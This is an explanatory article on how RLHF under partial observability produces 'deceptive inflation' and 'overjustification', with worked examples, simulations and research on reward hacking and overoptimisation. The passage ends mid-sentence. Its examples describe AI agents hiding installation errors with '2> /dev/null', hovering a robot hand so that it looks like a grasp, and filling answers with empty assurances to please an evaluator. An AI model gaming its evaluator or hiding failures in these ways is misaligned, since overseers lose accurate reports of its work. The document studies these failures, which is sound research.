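In psychology, the overjustification effect is a loss of interest in an activity after someone has received an expected reward for it. Lepper, Greene and Nisbett (1973) demonstrated it in *Undermining Children's Intrinsic Interest with Extrinsic Reward* with 51 nursery school children, aged three to five, who already liked to draw with felt-tip markers. Some of the children agreed to draw for a visitor to win a "Good Player" certificate with a gold seal and a ribbon. Others received the same certificate as a surprise after drawing. The rest drew and received no certificate.

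One to two weeks later, the children could play freely with the markers and other things, and nobody offered a reward. Those who had drawn for a promised certificate now spent about 8.6% of their time drawing, compared with 16.7% for those who had received nothing and 18.1% for those who had received a surprise certificate. The usual explanation is that children who like drawing already have a sufficient reason to draw. A promised certificate adds an unnecessary second reason, which is why the effect is called "overjustification", and the children may come to think they were drawing for the certificate.

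Psychologists still disagree about how general the effect is, and meta-analyses conflict. Lehtivuori (2023), in *When do extrinsic rewards undermine intrinsic motivation?*, pooled 142 laboratory experiments and found that rewards reduced how much people chose to do the activity afterwards, by 0.28 standard deviations on average, but had little effect on how interesting they said it was. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, a review of research relevant to autism, reports that the average effect was indistinguishable from zero across 65 data sets from people with intellectual and developmental disabilities.

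Lang and colleagues named overjustification after this effect, which they describe as people coming to depend on an outside source of motivation to keep working. The resemblance is fairly loose. In both cases, an incentive meant to encourage something ends up reducing it, but the RLHF definition compares two underestimation errors and two true returns, none of which represents interest or enjoyment.

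The timing also differs. The children drew less once nobody was offering certificates, whereas an overjustifying policy does worse work while the reward is still in force, because that work earns the reward, and it continues to do so after training ends. "Justification" has a different meaning too. In the psychological account, the children have too many reasons for their own behaviour, while an RLHF policy displays its work to somebody else. The dispute among psychologists therefore has no bearing on whether RLHF produces overjustification.

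## A worked example: installing software for an evaluator who reads the log

Lang and colleagues illustrate both failures with an AI agent that installs software on a user's computer. The agent types commands, and the computer's messages go into a log file. During training, an evaluator compares pairs of these logs. The evaluator can't look at the computer itself, so they miss anything that leaves no message.

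The examples are kept simple so that every return and error can be calculated by hand. Each run has two steps. The agent first installs software, which always works and leaves a success message. It then decides whether to attempt a second installation, which may fail. In Example B, the agent installs the programming language Python and then perhaps NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. In Example A, it installs the drivers for an Nvidia graphics card and then perhaps CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on it. The agent could also skip the first step, but that is never the best choice in the comparisons below.

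### Installing NumPy

Installing Python is worth 1. Installing NumPy adds 5 if it succeeds and subtracts 1 if it fails, and it succeeds half the time. After installing Python, the agent has three options:

- It can stop.
- It can install NumPy with default logging, which prints a message only if something goes wrong.
- It can install NumPy with verbose logging, which also prints a long report when the installation succeeds. The report proves that NumPy is there, but the evaluator would rather not have to read it. This costs 1, so a successful installation adds 4 instead of 5.

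A log that shows only Python is therefore ambiguous, because the agent may have installed NumPy with default logging or may have stopped. We call this a silent log, and we define the evaluator's trust as the probability they assign to a successful installation.

Take a sceptic with a trust of 10%. A run that installed both programs has a true return of 6, and a run that stopped after Python has a true return of 1. The sceptic therefore rates a silent log at 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5. A trusting evaluator, with a trust of 90%, rates the same log at 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 1 = 5.5. The two evaluators agree about every other log:

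| What happened after Python | What the log shows | True return | Sceptic's rating | Trusting evaluator's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NumPy installed, default logging | Python only | 6 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| Agent stopped | Python only | 1 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| NumPy installed, verbose logging | Python and a long report | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| NumPy failed | Python and an error | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, these ratings lead the sceptic to choose the long report over a silent log about 97% of the time in training. The trusting evaluator chooses the silent log about 62% of the time, because they think NumPy is probably installed anyway and they don't have to read the report.

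The average return of each policy follows from the table. Default logging leads to a run worth 6 half the time and a run worth 0 half the time, so its true return is 3. To the sceptic, the successful runs look as if they are worth 1.5, so its apparent return is 0.75. The other values come from the same calculation:

| Policy after Python | True return | Apparent return, sceptic | Apparent return, trusting evaluator |
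|---|---|---|---|
| Default logging | 3 | 0.75 | 2.75 |
| Verbose logging | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Stop | 1 | 1.5 | 5.5 |

Default logging is truly the best policy, but neither evaluator's feedback leads to it.

The sceptic's feedback leads to verbose logging, which is overjustification relative to default logging. The sceptic underrates default logging, the policy that training rejected, by 2.25 on average, but rates verbose logging correctly at 2.5. True return therefore falls from 3 to 2.5. There is no deception, since E+ is 0 for both policies.

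The trusting evaluator's feedback leads to an agent that installs Python and stops. The evaluator rates this agent at 5.5, although its work is worth 1. E+ rises from 0 to 4.5 and apparent return rises from 2.75 to 5.5, so this is deceptive inflation. It also meets the formal definition of overjustification, because E- falls from 0.25 to 0.

The formula for lost return (rise in E+, plus fall in E-, minus gain in apparent return) accounts for both results:

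- Sceptic, verbose logging: 0 + 2.25 − 1.75 = 0.5
- Trusting evaluator, stopping: 4.5 + 0.25 − 2.75 = 2

The first figure is just the penalty for the report, which is 1 in the half of runs that succeed. The second is the average value of trying to install NumPy, which the agent no longer does.

### Where the agent switches

Between the sceptic and the trusting evaluator there is a level of trust at which the agent changes its behaviour. If the evaluator's trust is t, a silent log has an apparent return of 6t + 1 × (1 − t) = 1 + 5t, and so does the policy of stopping. Verbose logging has an apparent return of 2.5 whatever the trust, because it never leaves a silent log. The two are equal when

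1 + 5t = 2.5, so t = 0.3

The agent uses verbose logging when the evaluator's trust is below 30% and stops when it is above 30%. The evaluator's loss compared with the best policy jumps from 0.5 at 29% trust to 2 at 31%.

Lang and colleagues give the general version. If the installation succeeds with probability p and the report costs r, verbose logging has an apparent return of p × (6 − r), and the switching point is

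t = (p × (6 − r) − 1) / 5

With r = 1, this simplifies to p − 0.2, so the switching point is always 20 percentage points below the installation's chance of success. Suppose an evaluator knows that half of all NumPy installations succeed, and carelessly assumes that half of all silent logs mean success. Their trust is 50%, which is above the switching point of 30%, so they get an agent that doesn't try.

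A larger penalty for reading the report lowers the switching point. With p = 0.5, each extra point of penalty lowers it by 0.1, so at a penalty of 3 it reaches the sceptic's 10%. Above 3, even the sceptic's feedback leads to an agent that stops, so scepticism leads to overjustification only when the penalty is small enough.

Default logging never has the highest apparent return, at any level of trust. Stopping always leaves a silent log, while default logging leaves a silent log if the installation succeeds and an error message if it fails. To the evaluator, trying to install NumPy this way seems only to add a risk of visible failure. With p = 0.5, the apparent return of default logging is half that of stopping. Even an evaluator with complete trust, who correctly rates default logging at 3, would rate stopping at 6.

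A different belief can therefore change which failure occurs in this example but can't produce the right behaviour. The agent would be indifferent between default logging and stopping only if the installation never failed.

### Installing CUDA to avoid suspicion

Verbose logging is a mild form of overjustification, since the agent only adds an unwanted report to otherwise correct work. In the CUDA example, the agent can do the wrong job.

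Installing the drivers is worth 1. Installing CUDA adds 10 if it succeeds and subtracts 5 if it fails. Success always leaves a message, and failure normally leaves an error message. The agent can hide the error by adding `2> /dev/null` to its command, which discards error messages. The evaluator dislikes hidden failures more than visible ones, so hiding the error subtracts another 1.

If the log shows only the drivers, the evaluator now can't tell whether the agent stopped there or tried to install CUDA, failed and hid the error. Filan had asked Emmons whether a successful installation would leave a message. In this version it does, and Emmons described this as the more realistic version of the problem.

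Suppose CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten, and an evaluator who sees no message about CUDA is 90% sure the agent is hiding a failure. The evaluator rates such a log at 0.9 × (−5) + 0.1 × 1 = −4.4.

| What happened after the drivers | What the log shows | True return | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | Drivers and CUDA | 11 | 11 |
| Agent stopped | Drivers only | 1 | −4.4 |
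| CUDA failed, error hidden | Drivers only | −5 | −4.4 |
| CUDA failed, error visible | Drivers and an error | −4 | −4 |

With such poor odds, the agent should stop, which has a true return of 1. Trying to install CUDA with errors visible has a true return of 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × (−4) = −2.5, and hiding the errors lowers it to −3.4.

Stopping has the highest true return but the lowest apparent return, at −4.4, compared with −2.86 for installing with hidden errors and −2.5 for installing with visible errors. Training therefore favours an agent that attempts the installation openly and fails nine times out of ten. E- falls from 5.4 to 0, E+ stays at 0, and true return falls from 1 to −2.5. This is overjustification without deception, and the formula again gives the loss in true return as 0 + 5.4 − 1.9 = 3.5.

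The agent would get better feedback by attempting the installation even if its chance of success were one in a million rather than one in ten. In the table, a visible failure, at −4, looks better to the evaluator than a log with no message about CUDA, at −4.4. With β = 1, the evaluator prefers the error message about 60% of the time. The attempt usually causes a real failure, but it shows the evaluator that the agent isn't hiding one.

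This comparison also gives the switching point. If the evaluator's suspicion is s and the extra cost of hiding is r, a log with no message about CUDA has an apparent return of 1 − s × (5 + r). It looks exactly as bad as a visible failure when

1 − s × (5 + r) = −4, so s = 5 / (5 + r)

With r = 1, this threshold is 5/6, or about 83%. The agent installs openly above the threshold, where errors look better to the evaluator than silence, and hides the errors below it.

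The agent never stops without trying the installation, whatever the evaluator believes. If it hides its errors, a failed installation leaves the same log as stopping, and a successful one leaves a success message. Hiding errors therefore has a higher apparent return than stopping whenever success is possible. Lang and colleagues prove that when the chance of success is above zero but below one in three, where stopping is best, naive RLHF can't find the best policy, however suspicious the evaluator is.

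A less suspicious evaluator teaches the agent to suppress its error messages. Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time, which makes it worth trying, and the evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a log with no message about CUDA hides a failure. Installing openly has a true and an apparent return of 3.5. Hiding the errors has a true return of 3 but an apparent return of 4.5, so training favours it, and E+ rises from 0 to 1.5. This is deceptive inflation, with a loss of 1.5 + 0 − 1 = 0.5. As Emmons told Filan, the agent could add `2> /dev/null` to a command by chance during training and get better feedback because the evaluator no longer sees the errors. If the evaluator's suspicion were above 83%, the agent would install openly, which is the best policy when the odds are even. The same suspicion did harm when the chance of success was one in ten. With an evaluator who is 90%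 suspicious, the agent installs openly in both cases, although the installation is worth attempting only when the odds are even.

### The simulation

Lang and colleagues also simulated both examples, with a synthetic evaluator in place of a person. They wrote the true rewards, the contents of each log and the evaluator's beliefs into the program and used them to calculate the exact probability of every choice, so the training data contained no random noise. The CUDA example has eight possible trajectories, which make 28 pairs to compare.

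The reward model was a list with one number for each state, such as "NumPy installed" or "installation failed". Following naive RLHF, Lang and colleagues adjusted the numbers over 113,400 training updates to predict the evaluator's choices as well as possible. They then used value iteration, a standard method for small problems, to find the policy with the highest learned reward.

They ran the four cases above ten times each. The results never varied between runs, and they matched the calculations:

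| Example | Chance of success | Evaluator's belief about a log with no second message | Learned behaviour | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NumPy | 50% | 10% likely to mean success | Verbose logging | 0.5 |
| NumPy | 50% | 90% likely to mean success | Stop after Python | 2 |
| CUDA | 10% | 90% likely to hide a failure | Install with errors visible | 3.5 |
| CUDA | 50% | 50% likely to hide a failure | Install with errors hidden | 0.5 |

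Such a simulation tests the proof's assumption that fitting a reward model and then optimising against it leads to the policy with the highest apparent return. It can't show how real evaluators behave, because it takes evaluators' beliefs as an input.

For a broader test, Lang and colleagues kept the chance of success at 50%. In the CUDA example, they varied the extra cost of hiding an error and the evaluator's suspicion. In the NumPy example, they varied the cost of the long report and the evaluator's trust. The CUDA agent switched from hiding errors to installing openly exactly where the formula predicts. The NumPy agent also matched the formula, except in four cases where it used verbose logging and the formula predicts that it would stop.

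Lang and colleagues don't explain the four exceptions, but the form of the reward model is a likely cause. The formula assumes that RLHF learns a separate return for each whole trajectory. The simulated reward model has only one number for a failed installation, and the NumPy example needs two. If the agent tries to install NumPy without Python, it fails, and the evaluator's rating drops by 1, from 0 for an empty log to −1. If the agent installs Python first and NumPy then fails, the rating drops from 1 + 5t for a silent log to 0, which is a drop of 2.5 at the switching point, where t is 0.3.

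A single number can't match both penalties, so the fitted value falls between them. The reward model therefore penalizes a failure after Python less than the evaluator does. This favours verbose logging over stopping, because only logging risks a failure, and all four exceptions go in this direction.

The CUDA example has no such conflict. To keep the algebra simple, Lang and colleagues assume that the evaluator is equally suspicious of an empty log and of one that mentions only the drivers. A visible error then changes the rating by the same amount in both situations, so one number fits both. This would explain why the CUDA results matched the formula perfectly.

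Emmons suggests that learning rewards for single states might help a policy drop the display and keep the good work. The simulated reward model did learn rewards for single states, but it still assumed the evaluator had seen everything, and it did not lead to the best policy in any of the four cases in the table.

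## What the definitions settle and what training has to supply

In all four simulated cases, the trained agent did worse than the best policy and showed deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The definitions alone guarantee part of this result. The rest depended on the evaluators' beliefs, the odds of a successful installation and how RLHF learns from choices.

### What follows from the definitions

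Filan remarked that overjustification is bad by definition because it lowers true return, and Emmons replied that "we're building the tension into the definition". The paper also shows that this tension can occur, so people sometimes have to choose between a better outcome and being better informed about it.

The theorem's algebra doesn't involve training either. Lang and colleagues state it separately in Lemma D.2. If one policy looks better than another but is worse, it must show at least one of the two faults relative to the other.

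It therefore also covers a homeowner who chooses between two builders from photographs. Suppose the first builder's work is worth 5 but looks worth 6, and the second's is worth 7 but looks worth 4. The homeowner overrates the first builder's work by 1, underrates the second's by 3, and picks the first. The first builder thus meets both definitions relative to the second, although nobody trained either of them.

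Filan suggested something similar, that the trade-off could arise whenever people pick what looks good to them, even if no system is trying to look good. Emmons wanted to check the mathematics first, but he thought the trade-off depends only on the difference between how good people think the world is and how good it is, and the lemma supports this.

### How often appearance and truth conflict

The lemma requires two policies, one with higher true return and the other with higher apparent return. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two reward functions "hackable" if such a pair of policies exists. It finds that such a pair almost always exists unless something restricts the available policies.

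Their simplest argument uses policies that decide what to do by a coin toss at the start of each run. Suppose the robot hand can grasp the object every time. Always grasping is the best policy by both standards, with a true return of 4 and an apparent return of 3. Always missing is the worst by both, at 0 and 0. Hovering has a true return of 0 but an apparent return of 3. A policy that grasps half the time and misses half the time has a true return of 2, which is better than hovering, but an apparent return of 1.5, which is worse.

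The same construction works in general. For any policy, one mixture of the best and worst policies matches its true return, and one matches its apparent return. If the two mixtures differ, every mixture between them conflicts with the original policy. Conflicts are avoided only if both returns rank all policies identically or one of the returns is the same for every policy. A tie in apparent return, like the one between grasping and hovering, is therefore enough to create a reversal between another pair of policies.

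Skalse and colleagues also prove this for policies that can't remember the result of a coin toss, provided that each reward depends only on a single state and action. Apparent return often doesn't have that form, but the coin-toss argument still applies because it uses only averages.

Restricting the policies can remove the conflict. In another of their examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. Suppose each policy is a fixed list of rooms to clean, and the evaluator never sees the kitchen and always makes the same guess about it. Then no list can look better than another and be worse, because the kitchen is never worth more than a visible room. But if the evaluator sees only the attic, cleaning the attic alone looks better than cleaning the other two rooms, though it is worth half as much.

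Even when a conflicting pair of policies exists, training may not end up with the worse one. Skalse and colleagues call hackability "far from a guarantee of hacking" and point out that some conflicts matter less than others. A robot learning to wash dishes might in principle do something enormously valuable that earns no reward, but it is unlikely to come across such behaviour in training.

### What training supplies

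The result that RLHF favours the policy with the highest apparent return applies to a particular way of learning, and a different way could avoid it. Lang and Forré derive it again in their model of features, for a learner that treats the evaluator's beliefs as facts. They compare this with weak-to-strong generalisation, in which developers train a strong model on the judgments of a weaker supervisor. Without additional techniques, this method makes the same faulty assumption but relies on the strong model's own tendencies to lead it to the true return anyway. A learner that can represent any return function and sees unlimited comparisons of every trajectory has to reproduce the evaluator's errors, so the method can work only if the data or what the learner can represent is limited.

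The policy that looks best to the evaluator may also be the best one. Open installation was both when CUDA had even odds and the evaluator was 90% suspicious. The evaluator misjudged some of the other policies, but this did no harm.

Which fault appears depends on both the rewards and the evaluator. Lang and colleagues show this in an environment that can be pictured as a building. A robot starts in a hall and makes three moves. Rooms B and C have cameras, while room A and the final room, T, do not. The robot can go straight to T and stay there, or pass through other rooms first. If it never appears on camera, the evaluator can't tell whether it went straight to T or through A, and in this version gives each a probability of 50%.

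In the first case, A is dangerous and has a reward of −10, and each step in T has a reward of 1. In the second, A is valuable, with a reward of 10, but hard to enter, and each step in T has a reward of −1. The robot gets into A on 30% of its attempts and otherwise ends up in B. Time in B or C earns no reward in either case.

| | A is dangerous | A is valuable |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy | Go straight to T | Try to enter A, then go to C |
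| Its true and apparent return | 3 and −2.5 | 2 and 2 |
| Policy that training favours | Go through B or C to T | Go straight to T |
| Its true and apparent return | 2 and 2 | −3 and 2.5 |
| Fault | Overjustification | Deceptive inflation |
| Loss | 1 | 5 |

The cameras and the evaluator's beliefs are the same in both cases. In the first, the robot detours past a camera to prove that it stayed out of A. In the second, it stays out of sight because the evaluator may think it reached A.

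The definitions don't determine the size of the loss either. In the formula for lost return, the changes in the two errors and in apparent return add up to the loss, but the formula doesn't fix any of them. If a step in T were worth 0.1 in the first case, the robot would make the same detour and lose only 0.1.

### An evaluator who knows the policy

The conflict between appearance and truth disappears if the evaluator knows exactly which policy is running, understands the environment and reasons correctly. Lang and colleagues prove this as Proposition D.1. Such an evaluator's belief about a trajectory s after seeing an observation o is the true probability, P(s | o, π). The average apparent return is then

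J_obs(π) = Σ P(o | π) × Σ P(s | o, π) × G(s)

where the first sum is over observations and the second over trajectories. For any one trajectory s, adding up P(o | π) × P(s | o, π) over all observations gives P(s | π), the probability that the policy produces s. So

J_obs(π) = Σ P(s | π) × G(s) = J(π)

Suppose a policy grasps the object in 30% of runs, hovers in 30% and visibly misses in 40%. An evaluator who knows these rates gives an apparent grasp a 50% chance of being real and rates it at 2. The average apparent return is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and the average true return is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. The evaluator still underrates each grasp by 2 and overrates each hover by 2, but these errors cancel in the average. Someone who saw none of the runs could also match the true average by rating every run at 1.2.

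If this holds for every policy, no policy can look better than another while being worse, so the lemma never applies. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, and weaker kinds of accuracy don't have the same effect.

A weaker way for an evaluator to be right is to be right on average over many possible policies. Suppose an evaluator knows that three in four robots always grasp and the rest always hover, but not which kind they are watching. They rate every apparent grasp at 3, which underrates the graspers by 1 and overrates the hoverers by 3. Over all robots, the average error is 0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × 3 = 0. But training selects between the two policies, and the evaluator's feedback does not favor grasping over hovering.

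The evaluator may also know the policy only while the comparisons take place. If the robot always grasps at that stage, the evaluator is right to rate every apparent grasp at 4. A reward model fitted to these ratings also gives 4 to hovering, and still does if the policy later learns to hover. To prevent this, the evaluator would have to learn about each change to the policy and rate its runs again. Emmons similarly told Filan that people would avoid these problems if their beliefs were accurate at all times.

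### Where the labels mislead

Like the hovering hand, the agent that installed Python and stopped counts as overjustifying, although it showed the evaluator nothing.

Suppose the cleaning robot's evaluator can't see the kitchen and thinks it is 50% likely to be clean. If the robot cleans all three rooms, its true return is 3 and its apparent return is 2.5. If it skips the kitchen, its true return falls to 2 and its apparent return stays at 2.5. Skipping the kitchen therefore meets the formula for overjustification, because the evaluator's underestimation error falls from 0.5 to 0 while true return falls by 1. It isn't deceptive inflation, because apparent return doesn't rise.

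A useful check is whether the evaluator now rates the same achievement more accurately. Verbose logging passes with the sceptical evaluator, who now rates a successful NumPy installation at its full value of 5 instead of 1.5. Stopping after Python and skipping the kitchen fail because they leave no achievement to rate.

The word "deceptive" can mislead too, if readers take it to mean that whatever misleads an evaluator must be a bad policy. Example D.7 in the appendix by Lang and colleagues separates the two. An agent has four actions, a, b, c and d. To the evaluator, a looks the same as b, and c looks the same as d. The evaluator thinks the two possibilities behind each observation are equally likely, and therefore rates both at their average. Sometimes an action slips and produces the result of another. The table fills in numbers that fit their four cases:

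| Values of a, b, c, d | Slip | Action that training favours | Its true and apparent return | Best action and its true return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, −20, 6, 4 | d becomes b, 1% | c | 6 and 5 | a, 8 |
| 8, −20, 6, 10 | d becomes b, 1% | c | 6 and 8 | d, 9.7 |
| 10, 6, 4, 0 | a becomes d, 50% | b | 6 and 8 | b, 6 |
| 10, 6, 4, 0 | b becomes d, 10% | a | 10 and 8 | a, 10 |

In the top row, the evaluator underrates c, but a would still be a better action. However, a looks the same to the evaluator as b, which is terrible. In the third row, the evaluator overrates b because it looks like a successful a, but b is still the best action available.

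The top two rows differ only in the value of d, which the agent doesn't choose in either. Changing that value from 4 to 10 turns c from an underrated action into an overrated one. Training favours c in both rows because it reliably produces the better-looking observation, and whether the evaluator overrates or underrates c is a by-product.

Lang and colleagues contrast their approach, which doesn't require intention, with research that defines deception as intentional. Under their definition, the agent in the third row would count as deceptive relative to an agent that chose c, a worse option that the evaluator also underrates. Finding deceptive inflation is therefore not evidence that an agent planned to deceive.

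### Which policy to compare with

The theorem doesn't hold for every reference policy, and Filan suggested that listeners find a counterexample with about three states. In one such counterexample, a robot can clean the back room (worth 10), idle there (worth 0), or clean the front room (worth 6). The evaluator sees only the front room and thinks a robot in the back room is 40% likely to be cleaning, so cleaning and idling there both look worth 4. Training therefore favours cleaning the front room.

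The trained policy shows overjustification compared with cleaning the back room, because underestimation error falls from 6 to 0 while true return falls from 10 to 6. Compared with idling, it shows neither deceptive inflation, because overestimation falls from 4 to 0, nor overjustification, because true return rises. The trained policy is still not the best one, so the theorem fails if idling is the reference.

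A policy with the highest apparent return can never look worse than its reference, which leaves four kinds of comparison:

| The trained policy, compared with the reference | Faults it can show | Must it show one? |
|---|---|---|
| Looks better and is worse | Either or both | Yes |
| Looks better and is at least as good | Deceptive inflation | No |
| Looks equally good and is worse | Overjustification | No |
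| Looks equally good and is at least as good | Neither | No |

A poor reference can make an improvement look suspicious. An agent whose work is worth 5 but looks worth 7 shows deceptive inflation relative to an agent that visibly does nothing, even though the first agent is more useful.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue for comparing a policy with a base policy, such as typical human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning, which is a less demanding reference than the best policy. A policy trained on a proxy counts as reward hacking if its true reward falls below that of the base policy. The proxy must also correlate with the true reward in the situations the base policy encounters, because otherwise it was never a reasonable proxy. In their view, a mediocre policy hasn't necessarily hacked the proxy.

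One of their tests shows how much depends on this choice. A simulated robot waters tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered. The base policy has a true reward of 5.86. Training on the proxy alone reduces this to 2.35, which counts as hacking. With a common penalty for moving away from the base policy, training on the proxy instead raises the true reward to 6.33, which doesn't count as hacking. But a robot trained on the true reward reaches 8.54, so the penalised robot still falls well short of what was possible.

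The two approaches fit together when the proxy is apparent return. Suppose a policy maximises apparent return but does worse than the base policy. Unless their apparent returns are equal, the lemma implies that the policy shows at least one of the faults relative to the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also compares just two policies, the one that is best by the learned reward and a reference policy. It proves, under its own assumptions, that the learned and true rewards do not rank them in opposite orders. This rules out the case where a fault is certain, but only relative to that reference policy. For example, the robot that cleans the front room passes the same test against idling but fails it against cleaning the back room.

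### Is the theorem true by construction?

A critic could object that the theorem only restates its assumptions in new terms. The two errors are the positive and negative parts of the difference between apparent and true return, and the definitions' other conditions, higher apparent return and lower true return, are the theorem's assumptions.

The algebra holds without an evaluator. If we replace apparent return with the number of lines in the log and define the two errors as before, any agent that writes a longer log and does worse work than another agent shows "deceptive inflation", "overjustification" or both. This follows from the definitions, so no experiment could find an exception, and we would learn nothing about deception from it.

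This objection is correct about the lemma, but the theorem also includes a claim about training. Lang and colleagues derive from their assumptions about evaluators that RLHF maximises apparent return, whereas nobody has a reason to think that it maximises the length of a log. The derivation could have failed, as it does when observations are random.

If an evaluator always assumes the worst trajectory that fits what they saw, they never overrate anything, so deceptive inflation is impossible. The theorem still applies, so any failure it covers must be overjustification. An evaluator who always assumes the best trajectory never underrates anything, so only deceptive inflation can occur.

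The building with the unseen rooms is an example. When A is dangerous, the pessimist rates a robot that stays out of sight at −8, and training still favours the detour, which loses 1. The optimist rates the same robot at 3 and gets the best policy. When A is valuable, the pessimist gets the best policy, while the optimist rates a robot that stays out of sight at 8 and loses 5. Someone who cared only about preventing deception would choose pessimism and might not expect any loss from it. With the theorem, they would know where to look for one.

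So the theorem indicates what kind of failure to expect under given assumptions, but it is not evidence that trained systems fail. It would still be true if every RLHF-trained system in use had the best possible policy.

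## What an imperfect reward model and strong optimisation add

The theorem assumes that evaluators answer unlimited comparisons and that training finds the policy with the highest apparent return. In practice, developers have limited data and stop training well before reaching an optimum. Limited data makes the reward model's score differ from apparent return, which adds a gap between evaluator and model to the existing gap between designer and evaluator. Because training stops early, the policy exploits only part of either gap.

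Lambert lists several sources of error in the reward model. It may be unable to represent the evaluators' preferences, or it may overfit the comparisons it was trained on. Training the policy then adds further errors.

Even errors that average out to zero do harm, because training favours high-scoring answers, which the reward model tends to overrate. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) works out a simple case in which the score is quality plus independent, normally distributed noise. If quality and noise vary equally, an answer that scores 4 points above average is on average only 2 points better. Quality still rises with the score, but half as fast. For quality to fall, the reward model's errors must be more systematic, as usually happens on answers unlike those in its training data.

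Stopping training early can also make the label "overjustification" misleading. A half-trained robot hand that succeeds half the time gives the evaluator fewer successful grasps to underrate than one that always succeeds, so it meets the formula for overjustification only because it fails more often.

### Overoptimisation

If developers train against a reward model for long enough, the policy's score keeps rising while its true quality peaks and then falls, which is called overoptimisation. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, where a system does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. An overoptimised policy gets better scores on new prompts too, but the score is an imperfect measure of quality.

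Gao and colleagues traced the curve in 2022. Human comparisons were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human evaluators to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels, then optimised against the small models and checked the results with the large one.

They measured how far each policy had moved from the starting model by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

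KL = Σ π(answer) × ln(π(answer) / π₀(answer)), summed over all answers

where π is the trained policy and π₀ the starting model. KL is 0 if nothing has changed. If the trained policy always gives an answer that the starting model gave 1% of the time, KL is ln 100, or about 4.6.

Gao and colleagues optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the starting model writes n answers and the small reward model picks one. With d as the square root of KL, the large model's score rose and fell as follows:

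Best-of-n: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α sets the initial rise and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors offset it. With the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain from best-of-n peaks at 1 when d = 2 and falls to zero at d = 4. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did barely better than chance.

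Overoptimisation occurs even without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with quality measured by GPT-4's judgements.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of more comparisons, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. Under this rule, the best achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of KL or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the square root of the logarithm only from about 2.5 to 3.6. The rule also indicates that each doubling of the data lets a policy safely move about 0.7 further in KL.

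Both studies used a larger reward model in place of the true objective. They therefore measured the gap between evaluator and model, and treated the gap between designer and evaluator as zero. If the large model had overrated some useless behaviour, more of that behaviour would have counted as an improvement. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work, and give the example of the robot hand that only appeared to grasp.

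An evaluator's errors can produce the same curve without any fitted reward model. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) had a small language model solve school mathematics problems and judge its own solutions. The reward depended on the probability the model assigned to "Yes" as the answer to "Is the answer correct?" They measured true accuracy with an answer key that was not used in training. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90% and later collapsed, while the reward kept rising. By then, the solutions were full of empty assurances that the answer was correct.

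Showing the evaluator the correct answer on 1% of the problems largely prevented the collapse, while averaging the verdicts of four evaluator models didn't. The evaluator had always seen the whole solution, so the problem was its inability to judge that solution.

### The penalty for moving away from the starting model

Developers usually subtract a penalty of λ × KL from the reward, and DPO is based on the same penalty. Under this penalty, the optimal policy's probability for each behaviour is the starting probability multiplied by exp(score / λ), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

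Suppose the robot hand can choose freely among four behaviours. Before training, it grasps the object 50% of the time, hovers 10%, visibly misses 39%, and spins wildly 1%. Grasping has a true return of 4, and the other three have a true return of 0. This time a real grasp shakes the picture, and the evaluator is 75% sure that a shaky picture shows a grasp, so they rate a real grasp at 3. Hovering gives a steady picture, which the evaluator always takes for a grasp and rates at 4. They rate missing and spinning at 0.

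An accurate reward model would reproduce these ratings. A flawed one has hardly seen any spinning and gives it a score of 6.

| Penalty λ | Flawed model: score | Apparent return | True return | Accurate model: score and apparent return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.96 | 1.90 | 2.00 | 1.90 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 3.05 | 2.71 | 2.51 | 2.86 | 2.65 |
| 1 | 3.82 | 2.61 | 2.02 | 3.27 | 2.53 |
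| 0.5 | 5.43 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 3.59 | 1.61 |
| None | 6.00 | 0 | 0 | 4.00 | 0 |

True return first rises and then falls as the penalty weakens, with either model. The hand ends up spinning with the flawed model and hovering with the accurate one.

The penalty limits how much a score can change the odds. The flawed model's 6 points multiply the odds of spinning rather than missing by about 20 at λ = 2, and by about 163,000 at λ = 0.5. A strong penalty therefore keeps an initially rare behaviour fairly rare, whether the evaluator or the reward model overrates it.

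But the penalty applies equally to deserved and undeserved points. With the accurate model and λ = 2, the hand still misses 12% of the time, and it hovers 22% of the time, more than twice as often as before. The overrated behaviours keep their high scores and return as soon as someone weakens the penalty.

Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty worked like stopping training early. At a given KL, the penalty made no measurable difference to the large model's score, though they warned that this might depend on their training settings. Lambert, however, describes a stronger penalty as reducing overoptimisation even at a given KL.

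### Reward as rent

In economics, rent-seeking means gaining income without producing anything of matching value, for example by exploiting a regulator's rules. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, apply the idea to RLHF, with the policy as the firm and the reward model as its regulator. After putting all rewards on a common scale, they define

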